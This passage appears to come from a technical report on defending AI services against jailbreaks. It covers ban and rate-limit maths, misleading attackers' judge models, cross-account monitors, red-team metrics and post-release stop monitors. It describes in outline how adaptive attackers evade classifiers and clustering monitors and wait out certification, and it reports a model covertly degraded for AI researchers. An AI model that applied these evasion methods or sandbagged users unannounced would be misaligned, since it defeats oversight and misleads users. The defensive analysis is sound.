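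They also proved a limit on what any defence can do, even one that interprets every request correctly. If the attacker has a fixed plan and cannot retry, the defence can work well as long as honest users keep recognizable, long-lived accounts, because the attacker's new accounts stand out. If honest users also arrive through new accounts, the defence cannot tell them from the attacker. If the attacker can retry and learn, the chance of a successful attack approaches 100% as retries increase, even when honest users keep long-lived accounts. This holds for any fixed low limit on wrongly blocked requests.

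The proof holds only if the operator cannot link the accounts. An operator can avoid its conclusion by linking identities more reliably or by making new accounts costly. Sun and colleagues recommend both.

### The race between success and a ban

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *e*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *b*. An attempt then has three possible outcomes: success, with probability *e*; a ban, with probability (1 − *e*)*b*; or neither, in which case the attacker tries again. Only the first two end the race, so the chance that an account succeeds before the operator bans it is

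success per account = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

If an attacker replaces each banned account, the average number of accounts they need is 1 divided by this number. The table uses an evasion rate of 0.1% and a price of $10 per account.

| Chance of a ban after a failure | Success per account | Average attempts per account | Average accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 91 | 11 | $110 |
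| 10% | 1.0% | 10 | 101 | $1,010 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | $10,000 |

The attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average in every row. Bans make those attempts more expensive but don't reduce their number, so they achieve almost nothing where accounts are free. When both probabilities are small, the result depends on the ratio of *e* to *b*, so halving the evasion rate helps about as much as doubling the chance of a ban.

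The rule for banning accounts matters a great deal to honest users. The hypothetical service described earlier wrongly blocks about 500 exchanges a day, so banning a random 10% of blocked users would remove about 50 honest people daily. If the operator instead bans an account at its tenth block, an attacker still has only a 1.0% chance of success per account. An honest user who sends 1,000 messages with a 0.05% false-alarm rate has about a 5% chance of being banned under the random rule and almost no chance under the tenth-block rule. But a biologist whose work triggers false alarms on 2% of messages would expect 20 blocks over the same 1,000 messages, so either rule would probably ban them.

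The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing. If the evasion rate changes, the average number of accounts needed is

1 + *b* × (average number of failures before the first success).

Attackers keep what they learned from an account after it is banned. If an attacker's evasion rate starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 attempts, the first success comes after about 285 attempts on average, compared with 1,000 if the rate stays at 0.1%. The attacker needs about 4 accounts if each attempt carries a 1% chance of a ban, or 29 if the chance is 10%. Without learning, the attacker would need about 11 or 101.

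Sharing attacks weakens bans even more. If someone posts a jailbreak that works half the time, and 10% of failures lead to a ban, anyone who copies it has a 91% chance of succeeding before being banned. A hundred attackers working separately would need about 10,100 accounts in total, while a group that shares its first success needs about 101 to find a working jailbreak and few more afterwards. Bans are therefore most useful while attackers are still searching.

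Account bans could have made the search by Davies and colleagues far more expensive. If the filter had flagged half of the 660,000 queries and 1% of flags had led to a ban, the attacker would have lost about 3,300 accounts. At $10 per account, the cost would have risen from $330 to more than $33,000. Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring batches of queries as well as single interactions, because their method triggered so many flags.

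### Misleading the attacker's judge

Attackers who automate their attempts also need to know which ones succeeded. When they send thousands of prompts, they use a second model, called a judge, to pick out the answers that seem to contain what they want. A person can verify only a few of those answers. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) proposes making the judge unreliable. When the filter detects an attack, the service returns an answer that looks cooperative but contains nothing harmful.

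Their model starts with a worst case in which every prompt would produce a harmful answer if the filter let it through. The filter misses a share *m* of harmful answers, and the judge wrongly rejects a share *j* of them. With ordinary blocking, the judge easily recognizes refusals, so everything it accepts is a real success. After *N* independent attempts, the attacker's chance of success is

1 − (1 − *m*(1 − *j*))ᴺ.

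This is the earlier campaign formula adjusted for the judge's mistakes, and it approaches 100% as *N* grows. Soosahabi and Namsani show that this holds even if the attempts aren't independent, as long as the chance of finding an acceptable answer doesn't shrink to zero.

Now suppose the judge accepts a share *s* of the misleading answers. The judge's precision, or the share of answers it accepts that are really harmful, becomes

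precision = *m*(1 − *j*) / (*m*(1 − *j*) + *s*(1 − *m*)).

If the attacker can verify only *K* of the accepted answers, the chance of success is at most 1 − (1 − precision)ᴷ, however many prompts the program sends. For example, suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful answers and the judge rejects 3% of harmful answers but accepts 71% of misleading ones. The judge's precision is then 6.7%, so the attacker's chance of success is at most 6.7% with one check and 29% with five.

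If the judge never rejects a harmful answer, the precision formula is the same as the formula for success before a ban, with *s* in place of *b*. A convincing false answer can stop the search as a ban would, and *s* can be far higher than any tolerable ban rate. If the filter misses only 0.1% of attacks and the judge accepts 71% of misleading answers, the attacker must read about 710 accepted answers on average to find a real one.

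Soosahabi and Namsani built a version of misdirection that combines a cooperative opening, harmless text loosely related to the request, and a follow-up question. Six judges accepted between 43% and 98% of these answers as successes. In simulated campaigns of 100 attempts with one check, misdirection kept the attacker's chance of success at or below 16.5%, while blocking often left it near 100%.

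They also ran three published attack programs against two small models, with 50 harmful goals for each pairing of program and model. When the filter blocked attempts, the programs succeeded on 6% to 20% of the goals. When it used misdirection instead, they succeeded on none of the goals in five of the six pairings and on 2% in the other. Misdirection also made one program stop after an average of about 7 attempts instead of about 36, usually because it had counted a misleading answer as a success.

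### Where misdirection fails

The bound depends on attackers being able to check only a limited number of attempts, and Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases where an attacker can easily verify every one. An attacker who wants a working exploit can test it by running the code. Misdirection should therefore be more useful in biology, where checking an answer may take expertise or laboratory work, than in much of cybersecurity.

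Attackers can also use stricter judges. When Soosahabi and Namsani combined the six judges under their strictest voting rule, they accepted only 8% of the misleading answers but also rejected 18% of the harmful ones. With five checks and a filter that misses 5% of attacks, this stricter judging raises the limit on the attacker's success from 29% to 88%. If the filter misses 1%, the limit is 39%, so misdirection still needs a good filter.

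An attack program adapted to account for misdirection succeeded on 2 of 50 goals (4%), compared with 5 of 50 (10%) against plain blocking. These counts are too small to establish with confidence that misdirection still helped.

Writing the misleading answers is also risky. When the researchers simply told a model with its refusals removed to mislead the attacker, some of its answers were actually harmful.

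The bigger problem is the effect on honest users. If the invented service replaced every block with a misleading answer, about 500 honest people a day would get plausible but useless text, with no sign that they should look elsewhere. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study this effect, and they accept that a chatbot may sometimes need to refuse clearly.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the model less effective on requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. After AI researchers objected, the company switched to visible fallbacks within days and apologized, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

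*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation of the trade-off between visible and invisible safeguards. Attackers can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim invisible ones more narrowly and release them quickly with few false alarms. But it called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" because users should know which safeguards apply to them.

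Visible safeguards also make mistakes easier to find. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" initially triggered a downgrade. The author could see the error and report it. An operator that uses misdirection at all would do better to reserve it for accounts with a long record of flags, so that few honest users receive it.

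### Slowing the search without deceiving users

An operator has several more open ways to limit learning, which differ in what they take from the attacker.

| Measure | Effect on attackers | Main weakness | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection across accounts | Connects attempts from different accounts | Attackers can disguise the connection | Stored histories, and blocks caused by other people's requests |
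| Rate limits | Spread the search over more time or accounts | New accounts | Interrupted work for specialists |
| Delayed bans | Hide which message caused the ban | Attempts continue in the meantime | Little chance to understand a mistake |
| Less informative refusals | Hide which stage fired | Success remains visible | Harder to correct a request |

#### Detection across accounts

Early defences for image classifiers stored each account's queries and banned accounts that sent too many similar ones. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) points out that an attacker with many accounts can easily defeat this defence. *Blacklight* (2020) avoided this weakness by storing queries from all accounts together and rejecting suspicious ones whichever account sent them.

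*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to language models. Its monitor scores each request for suspicion, groups it with similar requests from all users, and sends a group to a language model for review when enough suspicion builds up. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The monitor was tested on cyberattacks that an attacking program had split among many accounts, hidden in 100 times as much harmless traffic. It caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, compared with 55% for a standard monitor at the same false-alarm rate. The improvement is useful, but 1.47% is about thirty times the refusal rate of Anthropic's production classifiers. That comparison is rough because the two rates count different things. The monitor's advantage also shrank as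 harmless traffic increased, and real services probably have much more of it.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though it was not designed to. Six testers made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identities over two months and tended to reuse variants of the same attack after switching identities.

Unlike account bans, this kind of detection can limit the attacker's whole search. Suppose an operator recognizes a search after 200 related attempts and blocks everything like them. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of evading the filters, the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding before the block, whether the attempts came from one account or from 200.

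Related attempts are hard to keep together when the attacker tries to separate them. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a monitor of the same design on 35 harmful requests. Without it, two automated attacks got 77% and 80% of the requests past a classifier. The monitor cut these rates to 0% and 9%, but attacks adapted to it reached 97% to 100%. In some of these tests the attacker used the defender's grouping settings, which a real attacker would have to guess. The monitor also had no account information, so an operator that can see payment details or timing should do better.

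Sabolić and colleagues found that the monitor can also refuse honest users. After it blocks a group of requests, it refuses every later request that falls into that group, including harmless ones on the same subject. An attacker can provoke such blocks on purpose to make the defence too disruptive to keep.

Attacks split into innocent-looking pieces are even harder to detect. *Magnet* (2026) found that refusals made up a smaller share of failed attacks when the researchers spread the same requests over separate sessions, which leaves defenders fewer flags to connect. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that a monitor covering many conversations reduced misuse, but that such attacks could often evade it.

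Detection across sessions also requires keeping and searching private conversations. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) lists consent, retention and access to the records among the problems, and notes that the service would still miss activity spread across other providers or anonymous sessions. Some business customers have agreements that OpenAI won't retain their data, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes additional blocking of individual requests for these customers.

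#### Rate limits and charges

A rate limit spreads an attacker's attempts over more days or more accounts, but it doesn't reduce the number needed. At an evasion rate of 0.1%, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average. With a limit of 50 attempts per account per day, that takes 20 days on one account or one day on 20 accounts. Rate limits matter more against automated attacks that need hundreds of thousands of queries.

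Limiting the number of blocked requests is better than limiting all messages, because most honest users have very few blocks. Suppose an account loses access to sensitive subjects for the rest of the day after five blocks. Someone who sends 100 messages a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% will almost never reach the limit. A specialist who sends as many messages with a 5% false-alarm rate would reach it on more than half of working days. Verified access can help such users. For example, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a verification programme for life-science organizations.

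A milder version of the same idea is to charge for failed attempts. Anthropic bills customers for some refusals that come before any output, including those from its biology classifiers, to "disrupt coordinated attacks". It limits the charges to the categories with the fewest false alarms, but honest users still sometimes pay for an answer they don't get.

#### Delayed bans

Delaying a ban makes it harder for the attacker to tell which message caused it and gives the operator time to find connected accounts. But the attacker can keep trying during the delay. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of evading the filters, another 100 attempts bring a 9.5% chance of at least one success. The operator can reduce this risk by applying stricter filters to the account while investigating.

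For GPT-5, OpenAI says that an organization that repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold first gets an error and a warning email, then loses access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. The warning lets an honest business find the user responsible, but an attacker also learns from it that OpenAI has noticed. Anthropic's invited testers made nearly two attempts a minute. At that pace, an attacker could make about 19,000 attempts in seven days, so the filters on individual requests have to block harmful ones in the meantime.

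Businesses can give each user a stable identifier so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organization. OpenAI warns that this works only if the business stops blocked users from opening new accounts. It also says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, which makes a mistaken block very serious. Under its more lenient cybersecurity rules, OpenAI restricts a single user after human review and warnings, and customers can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends.

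#### Less informative refusals

An operator can return the same message whichever stage blocks a request. In the earlier two-layer example, this would raise the number of attempts an attacker needs from about 200 back towards 10,000. But the attacker can still see whether they got a useful answer, and that was enough for the attacks that Davies et al. and Sun et al. studied.

Vague refusals also make it harder for honest users to fix their requests. When a permitted request fails, OpenAI advises users to try again with a narrower scope and without unnecessary technical detail, but attackers can follow the same advice. One compromise is to name the broad subject that caused the block, such as biology, without revealing which stage fired or how close the request came to passing. Honest users would then know where to appeal, and attackers would learn little beyond what they could already guess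 from their own request.

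## Testing the filters and estimating the evasion rate before release

The calculations so far have taken the evasion rate as given, but an operator has to estimate it before release, when there are no real attackers to observe. Operators usually do this by red-teaming, which means paying people to attack the system or running programs that do. Red teams report results in several units, and the choice of unit can greatly change how secure a system appears. In tests of very similar safeguards on two Anthropic models, one set of attackers succeeded in about 0.002% of attempts and another in 5.4% of tasks.

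### Four measures of robustness

| Measure | Example of a result | Design question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a fixed set of attacks | 8.5% of stored prompts work | Is the new version better than the old one, and has an old weakness come back? |
| Success of an adaptive attacker within a limit | 12% of requests succeed within ten attempts | How much can an attacker achieve before the operator steps in? |
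| Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | 0.005 | How soon will a crowd of attackers find a serious weakness? |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | 7 hours | Who can afford to break the system, and how quickly must the operator be able to repair it? |

A fixed set of attacks is the cheapest to run, and it gives every version of a filter the same test. The comparison is fair only if the versions also have the same false-alarm rate, as they did when Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on stored attacks. Those attacks came from people whose exchanges had never been used to train the classifiers. The probe that read every layer let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that read fewer layers let through more. When the researchers combined two classifiers, they chose the weights using the same attacks they used to measure the result, which makes the combination look slightly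 better than it is.

Fixed test sets also favour new models. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a similar fixed set, OpenAI explains that attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had learned more than the style of one attacker, OpenAI took half of the prompts in that set from an attacker not used in training.

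The larger problem is that real attackers don't stick to a fixed list of attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that revised themselves after each failure. A panel of three models voted on every apparent success, which removes false successes but can't recover harmful answers that the first check missed.

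A test with an adaptive attacker and a limit on attempts measures the campaign success rate directly, without assuming that attempts are independent. The result applies only to attackers about as capable as the one in the test.

### What the Constitutional Classifiers++ counts can prove

Anthropic's tests of its four classifier systems are the largest published set of results of this kind from human testers. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. Language models graded the answers. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers at least half as good as an unguarded model's on more than five of the eight questions.

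The last column below is calculated from their counts, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, so that the count follows a Poisson distribution.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
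| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

For the production system, the upper end is the rate at which a test this long would have a 2.5% chance of finding one vulnerability or none. At that rate, the expected number is 5.57, and 5.57 divided by 198 thousand attempts is 0.028 per thousand. The lower end is the rate at which the test would have a 2.5% chance of finding one or more.

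The production system has the lowest measured rate, about a quarter of the oldest system's, but its interval runs from almost zero to well above 0.019, the oldest system's measured rate. Two rates can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap a little, so the systems should also be compared directly. That comparison is inconclusive too. If the two systems were equally secure, and 14 vulnerabilities fell at random across all 893,000 attempts, the production system would get one or none about 15% of the time. Three times as much testing, with vulnerabilities appearing at the same rate, would have reduced that figure to about 2%.

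There is better evidence that the three newer systems, as a group, are more secure than the oldest. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable only about 4% of the time. All three judge an answer together with its prompt, which the oldest system did not. So the counts support that change more strongly than the later move from an ordinary first-stage classifier to a probe.

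These rates measure how often an attempt finds a broad attack, not how often an attempt evades the filters. A message that extracts one harmful answer doesn't count, and an attack that does count may work nearly every time someone reuses it. At the production system's measured rate, an attacker with 10,000 attempts would have about a 5% chance of finding a broad attack, though across the rate's interval that chance ranges from 0.1% to 25%. A community that made a million attempts and shared its results could expect to find about five.

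#### Why dependent attempts weaken the comparison

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because red-team attempts are not independent. A tester who finds a promising idea sends hundreds of variants and may turn one weakness into several reports. If the oldest system's 13 vulnerabilities came from only five separate discoveries, the interval for its rate would widen to roughly 0.006 to 0.044 per thousand.

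The number of attempts is just as unreliable, because someone who automates tiny changes to a prompt can double it without trying anything new, making the filter look twice as secure. Cunningham and colleagues at least excluded users whose refusal rate was 5% or less, since many of them were probably using the free access for something else.

Testers also learn as they work, so their chance of success rises over time. The tester who found the one successful attack on the production system needed 30 hours. The system received 1,736 hours of testing in total. A hundred people working 17 hours each would have provided about the same amount, but they might all have stopped too early to find the attack.

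Conditions also changed between rounds. For the last two systems, Anthropic gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, replaced four of the eight target questions, and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. The sample questions probably made testers more effective, while the new rewards may have discouraged them from reporting attacks that answered only six questions. The systems also protected different Claude models.

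A bounty tests the filters only against the people who enter it. No participant found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions past the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Automated search has since beaten filters that had withstood long human testing, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in February 2026.

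### Expert hours

AISI attacks companies' models with their agreement and records how long its experts need to jailbreak them. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert effort on one model and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

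Two searches are very little data. If the models were equally hard to break and the experts had the same constant chance of success in every minute, one search would still last at least 40 times as long as the other about one time in twenty. The difference in the attacks is more convincing than the ratio, because a publicly known jailbreak worked on the first model, while the second required a new one.

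The improvement was also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies describes a single model that took about 5 hours to break for biology and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours to break. Coverage can be uneven even within one subject, and AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. An operator therefore needs a separate estimate for each attack route.

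Later results come mostly from cybersecurity, where AISI's experts have kept succeeding within hours or days.

| Model | Subject | Effort AISI needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two models | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two models | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours, in every round of testing |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cybersecurity | A few hours for single answers, and about two more days for some multi-step tasks |

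The rows do not rank the models. The Decoder reports that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious request tested, including multi-step tasks, and that AISI could not confirm how well OpenAI's final fix worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts in real time, none of which an ordinary attacker would have. On Fable 5, AISI could not reliably complete long tasks in the time it had. It warned that these results were interim and that the hours it spent could not be used to compare Fable with other models.

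Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric". They depend on the tester and what they already know. A team that has attacked a company's last three models starts with an advantage, so the number of hours could stay constant even if the defender has made real progress. Hours also measure only the effort of first finding an attack, not the effort of copying it.

Deterrence depends on how the cost of an attack compares with what the attacker stands to gain, and the two are easier to compare when the cost is measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

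Each new pairing of model and filter needs its own test, because a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. A more capable model can also make an old filter less effective, for instance if the model and the attacker can converse in a language that the filter doesn't understand.

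### Fable 5 before release

Anthropic tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in several ways, so the results show how much the choice of measure matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model sets the goal that the classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top red-teamers.

The test tasks included exploiting known flaws, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that if an attempt failed, the likely cause would be the safeguards blocking it rather than a lack of skill.

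| Test | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreaks, two that worked on one task each |
| Private bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks |
| Automated attacker, up to 400 turns per task | Fable 5 | 5.4% of tasks completed |
| Automated attacker, up to 400 turns per task | Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards | 56.6% of tasks completed |
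| 30 public jailbreaks, single requests | Fable 5 | 0% of harmful requests answered |

The public bounty took roughly 1,000 hours. By the same calculation as before, finding no universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.037 per thousand. That upper limit is about twice the rate measured for Anthropic's oldest classifiers, although the subject and the definition of success were different. Of the two bounties, only the private one attacked Fable itself, and its results don't rule out a success rate of one in 540 submissions.

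Bounty hunters also had less freedom than real attackers. They had no direct programmatic access to the model, which ruled out heavy automation, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic lists both limits among its reasons for caution.

The automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without trained refusals. It could split a task into small pieces, and it could go back and start again whenever the filters stopped it. This explains much of the gap between its 5.4% rate per task and the bounty's 0.002%. If each of the 400 turns were an independent try, 5.4% per task would mean about 0.014% per try, only seven times the bounty's rate. Most turns are not separate tries, so this is a rough guide at best.

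The drop from 56.6% to 5.4% is strong evidence that the new safeguards stop this particular attacker, but not that they would stop 95% of serious attacks. The tasks were mostly simple, and SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Anthropic as saying some were no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks. It had also used attacks from its own automated red-teamers to improve the classifiers, so the classifiers may do better against such an attacker than against an unfamiliar one.

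The last row of the table most clearly shows the risk of relying on a fixed set of attacks. An outside partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on the launch version, and none worked. AISI attacked the same version with methods it could adapt and got answers to single harmful requests within hours.

Other outside testers, working mostly on the modified Opus 4.8, had mixed results. Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days adapting an attack it had developed on earlier safeguards. It spent about five more days using a published automated method but found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent around 20 hours on a ransomware task without success.

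Test results can be hard to interpret even when nobody tries to evade the filters. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws into working exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs (over 99%), but the flag came after 27 turns on average. For long tasks, an operator also needs to know how much the model had done before the flag.

### A test plan

#### Attacker budget

The number of attempts in a test should depend on the attacker the operator wants to stop. Suppose the operator wants someone with 10,000 attempts to have at most a 10% chance of finding a broad jailbreak. The rate of discovery must be below about 0.0105 per thousand attempts. To bring the upper end of the 95% interval below that rate, testers would have to make about 350,000 attempts and find nothing, or about 530,000 and find one vulnerability. At the pace of Anthropic's testers, 350,000 attempts would take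 about 3,000 hours.

Because attempts depend on one another, the operator should also count results by team. If 20 teams work separately for 40 hours each and all fail, as many as 17% of such teams could still succeed. This figure holds even if each team's attempts are repetitive, as long as the teams don't share ideas and resemble the attackers the operator expects. Each team needs at least as much time as it took to find earlier ways past the filters.

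Testing with automated attackers requires a separate and much larger budget. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's safeguards. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, then on none after OpenAI strengthened the system. The 0% result applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI's experts kept finding others.

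#### Feedback

One group of testers should see only what a customer sees, with the same API access and freedom to start over. A second group should see more, such as which filter stage was triggered, because this helps them find weaknesses sooner. OpenAI gave its outside testers this kind of access for GPT-5.6.

Comparing the groups also shows how much of the protection comes from secrecy. If the second group succeeds in hours and the first fails for weeks, the filters depend on attackers not learning what the second group knew.

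Both groups should attack the complete product, because testing the classifiers alone would miss bugs in the surrounding software. Cunningham and colleagues found that such bugs could act as jailbreaks even when the classifiers worked properly.

#### Stopping rule

The operator should decide before the test when it will end. Stopping after a week with unusually few successful attacks makes the filters look better than they are, and stopping at the first successful attack tends to make them look worse. It is safer to stop because the results are precise than because they are good. AISI has released a tool called optstop for automated evaluations, which keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

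Repairs cause a similar problem. When the operator fixes a jailbreak that testers found, their earlier attempts were made on a different version from the one that will be released, so the count of attempts has to start again. But an operator that keeps repairing and retesting until a run finds no jailbreaks may pass by luck. A system that just fails the standard above would pass a single run of 350,000 attempts 2.5% of the time. Over 20 runs, if none of the repairs helped, it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. The operator can reduce this risk by reserving some testers and some attacks for the final version, and it should publish the number of rounds.

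#### Reporting

A useful report gives the number of successes and attempts for each subject, with an interval. It also lists the number of testers, their hours, what they could see and which version they attacked. It should state the false-alarm rate at the same thresholds and how the operator chose the attacks. AISI warned in November 2026 that this choice alone can make an evaluation of a monitor misleading.

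Successful attacks differ in how much damage they could do. Two attacks that beat Anthropic's oldest classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other, so an attacker would have got much poorer help. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, tested with blocking switched off, lowered the model's cybersecurity score only from 83.6% to 83.0%.

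Anthropic has published an early draft of a severity scale that would record such differences. According to Quartz (2026), the scale rates how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it works, how easily someone could weaponize it, and how easily others could discover it. An operator can publish those ratings, and the effort each attack took, without describing the attack.

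## Adjusting the filters after release

Red-team results cover only the testing period. An attacker who finds a weakness during a public bounty can withhold it and use it after release. The operator therefore has to keep checking the filters and decide in advance what would justify tightening or loosening them.

### Why a passed test does not limit later harm

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculated how much harm a patient attacker can do. An evaluator tests a system, issues a certificate that nobody can withdraw, and stops inspecting. The attacker leaves the system alone until then, so the evaluator sees exactly what a safe system would have produced. Once the certificate is out, the attacker starts to interfere. The expected number of extra harmful events is then at least

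*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − γ).

Here *H* is the number of uninspected uses that the certificate allows. The chance that a use ends in harm is *v* if the attacker interferes and *p* if nobody does. The evaluator certifies a system that nobody has interfered with at least 1 − γ of the time, so γ is the highest acceptable chance of failing a safe system. (*H* and *p* had other meanings in the inspection game.)

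Suppose a company tests an AI agent that can make payments, then lets it carry out 1,000 tasks unchecked. A safe agent passes the test at least 95% of the time. Harm occurs in 1% of tasks without interference and in 21% when an attacker interferes. The attacker can then cause harm in at least 190 more tasks on average (1,000 × 0.20 × 0.95).

A stricter test doesn't help, because the attacker does nothing during the test. Making the test stricter can lower the bound only by failing more systems that are safe, which raises γ. In one simulated robot task, Singh calculated that ruling out a harm rate one percentage point above the reference rate would take about 23,000 trials, but the budget allowed 40. Even with that many trials, the bound would still apply.

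Singh also tried the strategy on a simulated banking agent. After each of 48 certified test runs, the agent continued through four more tasks, once with an attacker and once without. Half of the 192 attacked tasks ended in a security violation, compared with none of the 191 tasks completed without an attacker.

Hiding the end of testing gives only limited protection. In another experiment, a language model acting as the attacker received hints about whether testing was still under way, which were right 80% of the time. On average, it estimated the chance that testing had ended at 7% during the tests and 74% afterwards.

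### Monitoring with the power to stop

The bound no longer applies if someone keeps monitoring the system and can stop it. Singh's monitor compares how likely the outcomes so far would be at an acceptable harm rate with how likely they would be at a range of higher rates. When the evidence for a higher rate passes a preset limit, the monitor stops the agent permanently. The operator can set the limit so that a safe agent has at most a 5% chance of ever being stopped.

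With this monitor, the largest possible excess of harmful events grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses. If the agent in the example ran 10,000 tasks without monitoring, an attacker could cause at least 1,900 extra harmful events. With the monitor and an acceptable rate of 1%, the excess would be at most about 430 by Singh's formula, even if the attacker could see the monitor's running score.

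In live tests with such an attacker, monitoring cut violations from an average of 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs and none of the 48 runs without an attack. But the average number of tasks completed also fell, from 24.00 to 12.21. Violations per completed task fell only from 50% to 31%, so most of the drop in violations came from completing fewer tasks.

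A chatbot operator can't shut down the whole service at every alarm, but it can suspend an account or a feature. The requirement that the monitor detect every harmful outcome is harder to meet, because an exchange that gets past a filter triggers no alarm. The operator therefore needs a second check on traffic that the filters have already passed.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a misuse detection method that Anthropic uses. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation, including the type of harm and the priority for human review. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the text. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate.

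At a million exchanges a day, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 false flags. That is far too many to block, but reviewers could manage them if they started with the highest priorities. The detection figures also leave out any misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

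### Fable 5 after launch

The closest real case to a revoked certificate is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew three days after releasing it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organizations |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells White House officials about a jailbreak of Fable |
| June 12 | The US Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
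| June 26 | The government lets approved US organizations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |
| August 7 | Anthropic announces narrower biology filters |

At launch, Fable's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a White House call arranged to discuss something else.

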